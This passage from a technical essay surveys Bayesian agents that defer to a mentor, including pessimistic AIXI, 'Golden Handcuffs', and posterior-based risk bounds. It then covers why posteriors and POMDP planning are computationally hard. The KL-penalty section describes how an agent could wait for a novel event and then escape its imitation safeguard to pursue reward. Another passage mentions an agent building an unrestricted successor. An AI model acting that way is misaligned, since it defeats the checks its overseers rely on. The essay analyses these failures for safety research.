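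If that prior is 2^−20, about one in a million, 1 − β must be near 10^−8, so the agent has to consider enough models to cover all but a hundred-millionth of its posterior. A prior of 2^−20 is high, since it corresponds to a 20-bit program, which is shorter than three characters of ordinary text. With a prior of 2^−100, 1 − β would have to be about 8 × 10^−33.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could begin by watching the mentor for a long time, which could make the probability of the true environment quite large before the agent takes over. This helps with w(μ) but not with c_E, because the two environments look exactly alike until E happens. The theorem also covers only events that a program can recognize within the time and memory limits the designer sets for the world-models, so it offers no protection against a catastrophe that takes longer to recognize.

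A pessimistic agent can still do more than imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Golden Handcuffs

A simpler way to make an agent cautious is to make it believe it could lose a great deal. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) widens the range of rewards that AIXI considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has almost nothing to gain from trying something new and potentially L to lose.

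The agent maximizes expected reward but hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the best value it expects is −1 or lower. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent thinks its best plan leads to a reward of either 1 forever or −1,000 forever. It hands over control if the probability of the bad outcome is at least 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. This amounts to an expected-loss threshold where the designer made up the size of the loss.

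The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that it can learn from its mentors. The chosen mentor stays in control for ln t ÷ (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's prospects are at least about as good as if its best mentor took over. They call this sublinear regret, though they too make the comparison from the agent's current situation. The result still improves on the earlier paper, which gave no rate and allowed only one mentor.

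The share of time that mentors are in control falls slowly. If γ is 0.99, a random handover around the millionth step has a probability of 1% but lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. Around the trillionth step, they are in control about 4% of the time.

### The price of a large L

The safety result again concerns events without precedent. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize the event E. If

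L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never triggers E until one of the mentors has. The reason is much the same as for the pessimistic agent. Some of AIXI's hypotheses match all past experience but give −L forever once E happens. Together they have a probability of at least about 2^−K(E), and L must be large enough for even this tiny probability to pull the expected value down to −1. Unlike the pessimistic agent's bound, this condition doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

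Even so, L grows exponentially with the complexity of the event, doubling with each additional bit. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 2^C × 2^100, where 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30.

A larger L also means that the agent may ask more often. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of steps on which low expected value triggers a handover is at most

L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

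With γ at 0.99, w(μ) at 2^−20 and C taken as zero, a 100-bit event gives a limit of about 2 × 10^33 queries. A mentor answering a billion queries a second would need about four million times the age of the universe to answer that many. The limit therefore offers no reassurance in practice, although it doesn't grow with time, so in theory these queries still become a negligible share of all steps.

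The performance guarantee also weakens, because its bound contains the square of L. With L at 2^100, the guarantee is not useful until the agent has taken more than 10^180 steps. These are upper limits, and an actual agent might do far better, but the paper contains no experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will be needed to find out whether any setting of L gives both acceptable safety and performance.

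They also point out that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve a useful result that requires more skill than any mentor has. Another danger is that the agent builds a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

### Bounding the risk of a single action

An agent could also use a broad posterior to check one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues want an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm under the true hypothesis. They compare the hypotheses to a committee with one member who is right, though no one can tell which. The average of the members' estimates may be too low, since the correct member may be in the minority, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's.

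A very broad set of hypotheses, however, will always include one that predicts disaster, so the method has to leave out the least plausible ones. Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis always remains in the set. The highest risk under any hypothesis in the set is then an upper limit on the true risk at every step. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 2^−20 and δ is 1%, α must be below about 10^−8, the same figure that the pessimistic agent needed for 1 − β.

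Bengio and colleagues have a simpler result for independent observations. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the risk it predicts, and uses the risk predicted by the hypothesis with the largest product. With enough data, that predicted risk is at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed, and they consider independence an unrealistic assumption because an agent's observations depend on its earlier actions.

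Their experiment used a slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 hypotheses about how much each arm paid. The machine exploded, ending the episode, if a payment was too high. The agent played for up to 25 steps and could not choose an arm whose estimated risk was above a set limit. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results depended heavily on α:

| Setting | Actions rejected | Explosions | Reward |
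|---|---|---|---|
| α close to 0 | almost all | few | low |
| Middling α | some | similar to using the average risk | similar to using the average risk |
| α close to 1 | few | frequent | higher, until explosions cut too many episodes short |

In this test, the true hypothesis had a prior of about 0.001, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any α above that. With a large α, the method usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The theorem held, but in the settings it covers, the agent could do very little. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might limit this overcaution, and leave the idea as an open problem.

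### When Bayesian caution backfires

A broad prior alone doesn't make an agent cautious. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a common safeguard for language models, in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for departing from a base policy that imitates people. The penalty, called KL divergence, becomes very large if the agent is likely to do something that the base policy almost never does. If the base policy were the trusted people themselves, the agent would have to avoid whatever they always avoid.

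In practice, the base policy is only a prediction of what these people would do. A good Bayesian imitator gives a reasonable probability to everything they actually do, but it may also give some probability to things they would never do. It is right to do so in a new situation, where it has too little evidence to rule much out. The agent can then take one of those actions at a modest penalty.

The proof uses almost the same construction as the proof for the pessimistic agent. For every model of how people behave, there is another that matches it until some new event E and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If E and the goal are both simple to describe, the second model's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator can't give it negligible weight. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can wait for a simple new event and then pursue reward almost freely,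 with a small total penalty over its lifetime. This is true however safely the people behaved and however much data the imitator learned from.

Hypotheses whose predictions change when a new event E occurs can therefore be useful or harmful, depending on how the agent uses them. The pessimistic agent treats them as warnings and avoids E. If an agent is only penalized for straying from a Bayesian imitator, these hypotheses can lower the penalty for behaving differently once E has occurred.

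More data helps only a little. It raises the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with this kind of penalty, and found that it exploited the base model's failure to assign very low probability to simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

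Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person would do, instead of spreading its probability over many guesses. In theory this avoids the problem. But exact calculation is intractable for this imitator as well, and they say they currently lack the tools to test it.

### What these agents can compute

No algorithm can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly. To update the probability of a program, the agent must know what the program outputs next, but some programs run forever without producing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them. Running more programs for longer gives tighter lower bounds on the prior probability of a sequence of observations, but it never shows how far the current bound is from the true value.

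The decision to ask has the same problem. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable and that its safety trigger is undecidable, so no algorithm can always determine whether the expected value has fallen to −1. A real machine could only estimate the right moments to hand over, which the theoretical agent identifies exactly.

Limiting the time and memory that each world-model may use makes the calculation possible in principle. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm in which their pessimistic agent checks hypotheses in order of prior probability and stops when the rest have too little prior weight to affect which models belong in the top set. This takes longer as observations accumulate. If the best hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 1/2, it gives a sequence of 100 observations a probability of 2^−100. The agent can then safely ignore the unchecked hypotheses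 only if their total prior weight is less than that.

The agent also has to plan, which Cohen and Hutter's algorithm does by considering every possible history up to the point where later rewards hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that point is 459 steps away. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8^459 histories of that length, or about 10^414. Cohen and Hutter say that they give up tractability to get their guarantee, and that the agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple. They hope that approximations will preserve its caution, but they don't prove that any will.

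Bengio and colleagues' method needs less planning because it judges one action at a time. But they say that finding the method's set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, and that a full description of the world will usually be too large to work with. They also leave open how to correct for errors in an approximate posterior. An agent that searches for high reward might find exactly the actions whose risk the approximation underestimates.

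## Why the posterior becomes too expensive to compute

Most of the computation in Bayes' rule goes into the denominator, which is a sum over all the hypotheses. The robot can work out which of two hypotheses is more likely without this sum, but it needs an actual probability to apply a rule such as "ask if the risk is above 0.2%".

Even a very small environment has far too many hypotheses to add up. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, and an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. There are 40 combinations of state and action, and each can lead to any of the 10 states, which makes 10^40 hypotheses. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe. If the next state is instead partly random, each transition probability can be any number between 0 and 1, and the sum becomes an integral over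 360 unknown numbers. A prior over all computer programs is harder still, because no algorithm can compute the sum exactly.

### When updating is only counting

The robot may not need to list the worlds. If its prior treats the 40 combinations as independent, the result of one action in one state is no evidence about the other combinations. The posterior then splits into 40 parts with 10 probabilities each, and the robot has to store only 400 numbers.

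Randomness in the outcomes adds little computation. The usual prior, a Dirichlet, gives every possible outcome a small starting count, often 1. The robot adds 1 to an outcome's count each time it sees that outcome, and estimates the outcome's probability by dividing its count by the total. In the surgical example, the robot asks for help unless the risk of disaster is below 1 in 505. If it starts with a count of 1 for disaster and 1 for a safe cut, it must watch 504 safe cuts before it will make the cut itself.

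However, those 504 cuts inform the robot's estimate of the risk only in the state where the surgeon made them. There are about 10^3,010 possible black-and-white pictures of 100 × 100 pixels, so a robot that treats each picture as a state will practically never see the same state twice. Its estimate of the risk in a new state is always the one it started with. If that estimate is above the threshold, the robot calls the surgeon at every step, and if it is below, the robot never calls her.

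To learn about one state from another, the robot needs a prior that links them. Suppose the danger of a cut depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about the patient, such as whether the vessels run close to the surface, and the same facts matter in every picture. The robot can then learn something about all the other cuts from each one it watches. But 30 facts have about a billion combinations, and 100 have about 10^30.

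The robot needs more than a separate probability for each fact, because evidence can make independent facts dependent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a vessel and a 5% chance of a faulty sensor, and the sensor registers a pulse if either is present and not otherwise. After a pulse, the probability of a vessel is about 69% and that of a fault about 34%. If the robot then discovers that the sensor is faulty, the probability of a vessel falls back to 10%. The robot can't work this out from the 69% and the 34% alone, because it also needs the probability that both are present.

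### What the hardness theorems prove

A Bayesian network represents such links compactly, using a diagram with one point per variable and arrows showing which variables directly influence which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its influences' values. If each of 100 yes-or-no facts has at most three influences, the tables need at most 800 numbers, while a full list of combinations would need about 10^30.

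A compact description can still be hard to compute with. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the main results. In 1990, Cooper proved that computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

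The proof turns a formula into a network. Each letter in the formula becomes a variable that is true or false with equal probability, and further variables compute whether the whole formula is true. If a formula with 50 letters has exactly one solution, it is true with probability 2^−50, and if it has no solution, the probability is 0. An algorithm that could compute this probability exactly would therefore also determine whether the formula has a solution.

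A robot that compares a risk with a threshold could often manage with an approximation. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that this is NP-hard as well, for two kinds of approximation. If p is the true probability and V the estimate, they require either

p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε (absolute error)

or

p ÷ (1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p × (1 + ε) (relative error)

The network above shows why a small relative error is hard to guarantee. V must be 0 if p is 0 and positive if p is 2^−50, so even a very loose estimate distinguishes the two cases.

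An estimate with an absolute error of 0.1 can't distinguish 0 from 2^−50, but evidence can magnify the difference. Suppose an alarm has two possible causes, one that requires the formula to be true and another that is a coincidence with a probability of 2^−100. Once the alarm has sounded, the posterior probability that the formula is the cause is almost 1 if the formula has a solution and exactly 0 if it has none, so even a rough estimate would show whether a solution exists. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* puts the limit at an error of 0.5, which an algorithm can guarantee by always answering "one half", while guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard.

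Huggins explains that a fast randomized algorithm could approximate these probabilities reliably only if every problem in NP had one too, which theorists doubt. Roth later showed that relative approximation is as hard as counting all the solutions to a formula, which is probably much harder than finding one. Researchers also use weaker versions of the problem, hoping they will be easier, but Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) found in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that several bring no real gain in efficiency.

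### Whether the worst case matters

These theorems all concern the worst case, and a robot's model of a patient may look nothing like a logic puzzle. Approximate methods often work well on real problems, but that does not necessarily mean approximation has solved the difficulty.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object to this conclusion. They were responding to cognitive scientists who had answered the hardness results by saying that the mind only approximates Bayesian inference. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, the most likely assignment of true and false to a set of hypotheses, given the observations. This is a different task from computing a posterior probability, but it is also NP-hard. So is finding an assignment whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability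 is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1.

Kwisthout and colleagues argue that approximate algorithms can be both fast and accurate only on inputs for which the problem was already tractable. Anyone who claims that an approximation is tractable therefore has to say which inputs it will receive and show that the problem is tractable for those inputs.

The best-known restriction of this kind limits a network's treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables that an algorithm must consider together. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that exact inference is tractable if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, while researchers know less about when approximate inference is tractable. A chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables is easy because the algorithm handles two neighbours at a time. A square map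 of tissue in which each spot influences the next ones is much harder, because its treewidth is at least the length of its side. A 10 × 10 map needs tables with at least about 2,000 entries, and a 100 × 100 map needs more than 10^30.

Another restriction applies to the probabilities themselves. In 1997, Dagum and Luby published a fast randomized algorithm with a small relative error for networks without extreme probabilities. The guarantee requires that, for each value of each variable, the ratio between the value's highest and lowest probabilities, as the variables that influence it change, grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. A sensor that registers a pulse 80% of the time over a vessel and 10% of the time elsewhere has a ratio of 8, which is harmless.

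But a trap violates this condition, because the probability of moving to a good state is 0 from a trap and positive from other states, which makes the ratio infinite. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to environments with permanent mistakes, where asking for help matters most. Inference can still be easy in such an environment, for example when the network is small.

Some linked priors also take little computation. A Gaussian process, for example, assumes that nearby states have similar values. With the usual assumptions about noise, the time to compute its exact posterior grows only as the cube of the number of observations. So a designer who knows the task well may be able to choose a model that the robot can compute with. This is much harder for a general-purpose agent, because its designer doesn't know in advance which facts will be linked.

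### Where the probability lies

When the hypotheses are neural networks, each hypothesis is one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Averaging the networks' predictions over the posterior means computing an integral with one dimension for every weight, which is difficult because there may be millions of weights.

The simplest way to approximate an integral is to evaluate the integrand on a grid. But Betancourt (2017) notes in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that a grid with N points along each of D dimensions has N^D points. Ten points along each of 100 dimensions would make 10^100 points, most of them where the posterior is negligible.

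Looking only near the peak of the posterior doesn't work either. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions there is hardly any volume near the peak. Betancourt illustrates this by dividing each dimension into three equal parts. The central box takes up 1/3 of the space in one dimension, 1/9 in two and 1/27 in three. Far from the peak there is plenty of volume but almost no density. Nearly all the probability lies in a thin region in between, called the typical set.

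For example, almost every random draw from a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, lands between 29 and 34 units from the peak. At a typical distance of about 32 units, the density is only about 10^−217 of its value at the peak, but the volume there is large enough to compensate for the low density.

### How Markov chain Monte Carlo explores it

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of methods for finding the typical set and wandering through it. The best-known version works as follows:

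1. Start from any setting of the weights.
2. Propose a small random change.
3. Divide the posterior density of the new setting by that of the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, make the change. If not, make it with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current setting and return to step 2.

Both densities in step 3 are divided by the same sum, so it cancels and the robot never has to compute it. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If 2% of the recorded settings predict a disaster, the robot can estimate the total posterior probability of such settings at 2%.

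The chain may have to run for a very long time. To estimate a probability of 0.2% with a typical error of a tenth of its value, the robot needs about 50,000 independent samples. Successive steps of a chain resemble each other, so statisticians convert the number of steps into an effective number of independent samples. If 100 steps are worth one independent sample, the robot needs 5 million steps.

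Random changes become less useful as the number of dimensions grows. Betancourt explains that most directions lead out of the typical set, so the chain rejects nearly all large changes, while small ones barely move it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to choose a direction. It gives the current setting some momentum, and the slope bends its path around the peak, as gravity keeps a satellite in orbit. The setting can then travel a long distance before the next sample. But every small step along the path requires the slope, and computing the slope exactly takes a pass through all the data.

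### Why separate modes trap a chain

A posterior may also have several peaks, or modes, with regions of very low probability between them. A sampler can take exponentially long to cross such a region.

Suppose the robot describes a patient with 100 yes-or-no facts, and the evidence so far leaves two types of anatomy equally likely. In one type, each fact is true with a probability of 90%, and in the other with a probability of 10%. The chain changes at most one fact per step. To get from one type to the other, it has to pass through a description in which exactly 50 facts are true. The total posterior probability of all such descriptions is

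(number of ways to choose 50 facts from 100) × 0.9^50 × 0.1^50 ≈ 5 × 10^−24

If the chain starts from a random draw from the posterior, its chance of being at such a description is 5 × 10^−24 at every step, so its chance of reaching one within 10^22 steps is at most about 5%. With 200 facts, the probability per step falls to about 2 × 10^−46, so doubling the number of facts roughly squares the waiting time. This holds for any rule for picking the next fact to change, as long as the chain's long-run distribution is the posterior.

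Suppose a vessel lies under the cut in only one of the two types. A chain that begins in the other type will give a risk estimate near zero, when the true risk is 50%, and its record will look steady. Several chains with different starting points may reveal the second type, but the number that end up in each type depends on where they started and may be a poor guide to how likely each type is. A designer who knew about both types could let the chain switch between them in one jump, so the real difficulty is modes that nobody has thought of.

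Betancourt describes another way a chain can get stuck. If part of the typical set is narrow and sharply curved, the chain may miss it for a long time and then stay near its edge. The usual check is R̂ ("R-hat"), a statistic that compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each. It should be close to 1. A larger value means that the chains have given different results, but a value near 1 can't rule out a region that all of them have missed.

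### When each hypothesis is expensive too

So far, the robot could easily work out how well a single hypothesis fits the evidence, but it can't always do so when it is uncertain about what its designer wants. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the reward function it was given as evidence about the true reward, because the designer wrote it with only the training environment in mind. If a surgical robot trained on tissue without nerves, a reward function that ignores nerves is weak evidence about whether damaging them is acceptable.

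The agent assumes that the designer tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in training. The probability that she writes a particular function, if the true reward is r, is

exp(β × V(r, written function)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × V(r, f)) over every function f she could have written)

Here V(r, f) is the true reward that the agent would earn in training if it followed the best policy for f, and β describes how reliably the designer chooses well. The agent must solve a planning problem to find that policy before it can calculate V. With 1,000 candidate functions, it must solve 1,000 planning problems and then add up a million terms, 1,000 for each possible true reward. If a reward function gives each of 10 features one of 10 weights, there are 10^10 candidates, and the number of terms rises to 10^20.

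Markov chain Monte Carlo removes the sum in Bayes' rule, which is the same for every hypothesis and so cancels when the chain compares two of them. It doesn't remove the second sum, inside the formula above, because that sum depends on r. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable.

In 2018, Mindermann and colleagues extended the method to an agent that asks questions, which Plaut and colleagues list among the Bayesian approaches to asking for help. The agent shows the designer a few reward functions and asks which one she would choose for training. This makes the inner sum short, since it covers only the functions shown. But the agent also has to decide which functions to show, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five from 1,000. To evaluate each set, it has to consider how every possible answer would change its posterior.

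### What it has cost to sample neural networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes the most thorough early attempt to sample the posterior of a modern neural network. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. One of their networks was ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, whereas most papers on Bayesian neural networks used no more than 5,000. Each sample took 70,248 steps, so 60 million passes would produce only about 850 samples. If networks that predict a disaster made up 0.2% of the posterior, 850 samples would contain fewer than two of them on average.

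Even then, the chains did not explore the posterior fully. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 had an R̂ below 1.1, but some individual weights had very large R̂ values. In a forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the chains probably missed the true posterior. He thinks they may have spent too much time in small modes and too little in large ones, a problem that similar predictions across chains would not reveal.

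Bushnaq begins by claiming that the sampled networks generalized worse than ordinary ones, but Izmailov and colleagues report significant gains over standard training in their abstract. His point about the weights doesn't depend on this claim, though, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge the poor mixing. For a robot deciding whether to ask for help, predictions matter more than weights, so the agreement between chains is somewhat reassuring. But the chains could agree and still assign the wrong probability to a mode in which the cut is dangerous.

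Sampling has since become much cheaper. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it now takes about as long as the ordinary training that comes before it, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. They support sampling, and they collected these results from papers of 2025 and 2026:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
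| Vision Transformer | 22 million | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The Llama 3 experiment is the largest, but it sampled less than 3% of the language model's weights and kept the rest fixed, so the result leaves out any uncertainty about the rest. Sampling also made the model slightly worse at predicting English text. Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling billions of weights is currently infeasible for most practitioners, though they add that the same is true of ordinary training at that scale.

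Part of the saving comes from using a small batch of data at each step instead of all of it, so the slope is only an estimate, and its errors can distort the posterior. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, prove that one recent method converges to the wrong distribution if these errors are larger in some directions than in others. In a test with only 10 dimensions, a normalized measure of the squared error was 0.003 when they added equal noise in all directions and 0.502 when the noise was correlated. A correction reduced the error with correlated noise to 0.055, still hundreds of times the 0.0001 they obtained with exact slopes.

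Starting the chains from a good setting found by ordinary training also saves computation. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, sample around modes found this way. Their error bounds assume a posterior with a single mode, which neural networks generally don't have. The method can describe the uncertainty around each mode it starts from, but it may miss modes that training never reached.

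The agent also has to use the samples every time it makes a decision. Each sample is a complete network, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, even when 10 processor cores share the work. If one network needed 10 milliseconds to assess a cut, the surgical robot might take 10 seconds to decide whether to call the surgeon. Sommer and Rügamer suggest compressing many samples into a few, but they note that estimating rare events takes more samples than estimating an average. A compressed set that predicts well on ordinary inputs could therefore be too small to show a 0.2% risk.

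Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee that a chain has converged in a large network with a realistic amount of computation. They want a substantially better approximation than the alternatives provide, and the results in the table suggest that sampling can often achieve this. But those results measure accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, not whether a network can distinguish a 0.1% risk of disaster from a 1% risk.

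## Why planning is hard even with the posterior in hand

If the surgical robot had the exact posterior at every step without having to compute it, it could apply the expected-loss threshold immediately. But the threshold accounts only for the current decision, and an answer from the surgeon may also help with later ones.

For example, suppose there are two ways to close a wound. One is worth 1 and the other 0.8, and the robot has no idea which is which. Guessing loses 0.1 on average and a query loses 0.2, so under the threshold rule the robot guesses. Scars take months to form, so it never finds out from its own work which method is better. Over 100 operations, guessing loses 10 on average, while a single query at the start loses 0.2.

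To see this, the robot has to look ahead to the other 99 operations. It also has to consider whether it might eventually learn the same thing without asking, and whether the surgeon will still be available. The best time to ask therefore depends on what the robot will believe later and how it will act on those beliefs.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

A Bayes-adaptive MDP makes the agent's belief part of the state. Its states are pairs (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the posterior over world-models. If b(m) is the probability of model m, the chance of moving to state s′ after action a is an average over the models:

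P(s′ | s, b, a) = sum over m of b(m) × P_m(s′ | s, a)

In the earlier example, the robot puts the probability of a vessel at 47% and expects a cut to cause bleeding about 15% of the time. Bleeding would raise the probability of a vessel to 96%, and no bleeding would lower it to 39%.

The value of a pair is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

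V(s, b) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′)]

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and b′ is the posterior after the agent takes action a and reaches s′. A query is another action, whose reward includes the penalty for asking and whose outcome includes the mentor's answer. The benefit of the answer appears in V(s′, b′), because an agent with a better belief makes better choices. A Bayes-optimal policy, one that solves this equation, asks exactly when asking is worthwhile under the agent's prior.

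*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) points out that the agent knows all the probabilities in this larger MDP, so it could in principle solve it by ordinary planning. The difficulty is the number of states. With 10 ordinary states and 4 actions, each step can turn out in 40 ways, so there are up to 40^10, or about 10^16, histories after ten steps. A computer that checked a billion histories per second would need about four months for ten steps and more than 500 years for twelve.

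Some histories lead to the same belief. If the robot updates by counting, its belief depends only on how many times each outcome has occurred, not on the order. For a slot machine with two arms, each of which either pays or doesn't, ten pulls have about a million possible histories but only 286 possible sets of counts. Grouping histories by their counts helps much less in the larger problem, which has 400 combinations of state, action and next state to count. After 1,000 steps, there could be as many as 10^362 sets of counts, compared with 10^1,602 histories.

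### Planning with hidden information

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and sees the state, it can find the best policy in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that the same problem is PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, where part of the state is hidden. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP and probably much harder ones. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is NP-complete.

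They also show that even if the designer could compute for as long as she liked beforehand, the agent probably couldn't follow an optimal policy with only polynomial time and memory while it acts.

These results assume a limited number of steps. Without a limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Discounting later rewards doesn't make the exact question decidable, but it does let an agent get as close to the best value as it likes by planning far enough ahead.

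Simpler policies are not much easier to find. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description, for a limited number of steps, is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is a class of problems in which even checking a proposed solution may require counting the solutions of a logical formula. Accepting a slightly worse policy does not generally help either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of POMDP are unlikely to guarantee a result within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best.

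An agent that is uncertain only about its world-model faces a special kind of POMDP, in which it sees the ordinary state and the hidden part, the true model, never changes. This kind can be easier to solve than the general problem. With only two hypotheses, for example, the belief is a single number, and the agent can plan over a fine grid of that number's possible values.

### Finding a way back

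Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, given a belief over MDPs, it is NP-hard in general to decide whether a δ-safe policy exists. They call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, a single return policy brings it home with a probability of at least δ, averaged over the belief.

Their proof turns a logical formula into a map. The formula is a list of conditions, each with up to three ways to satisfy it. The way home has one section for each condition, with three routes through it. A route is open only if the corresponding letter in the formula has the right value. The agent considers all combinations of true and false equally likely, so its belief takes no effort to compute. But the agent has a chance of getting home only if the formula has a solution, so all the difficulty is in planning.

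However, like the proofs about inference, this proof relies on the difficulty of distinguishing a tiny probability from zero, so it doesn't show that it is hard to distinguish a policy that is 98% safe from one that is 50% safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hard problem by imposing a stricter safety condition that is easier to check. The agent plans with the average transition probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every transition it is unsure about. Suppose the robot's instrument is stuck, and there is a 90% chance that pulling always frees it and a 10% chance that pulling never does. The penalty for a pull is 0.18, and the method's estimate of the chance of getting free is 80%, when the true chance is 90%. It therefore overestimates the chance of staying stuck by a factor of two, 20% instead of 10%. Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments also found that the method was cautious by a factor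 of two.

The experiment used a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could get stuck in craters because it could go down much steeper slopes than it could climb. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured as the reduction in entropy.

| Required chance of return | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
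| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safe versions took three to seven times as long to plan each step, which is acceptable for a slow rover. But the rover had nobody to ask, so it could only avoid places it might not be able to leave. A mentor who knew the terrain could have told it which of those places were safe.

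### Choosing which questions to ask

Planning is also hard when the agent only has to choose a set of questions before making its decisions. But *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives an efficient algorithm for variables that form a chain, where each depends directly only on its neighbours, such as the temperature in a room from hour to hour. The algorithm finds the best plan, including how each question should depend on earlier answers. For 100 yes-or-no variables and a budget of 10 questions, it needs about 130 million evaluations, which an ordinary computer can handle.

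The problem becomes much harder in a naive Bayes model, where one hidden fact influences many clues that are otherwise independent. Inference is easy, since the robot only multiplies the odds by one factor for each clue. But Krause and Guestrin prove that calculating the value of a set of questions is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and that approximating that value to within any factor is NP-hard. The value is an average over all possible answers, and 100 yes-or-no questions have 2^100 possible sets of answers.

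The robot could estimate this average by drawing answers at random, if an absolute error is acceptable. It would still have to decide which questions to ask, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 questions from 100. Inference is also efficient in polytrees, which are Bayesian networks with no loops even ignoring the direction of the arrows, but Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing the best set of questions in them is NP^PP-complete.

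### When one step of lookahead is too short

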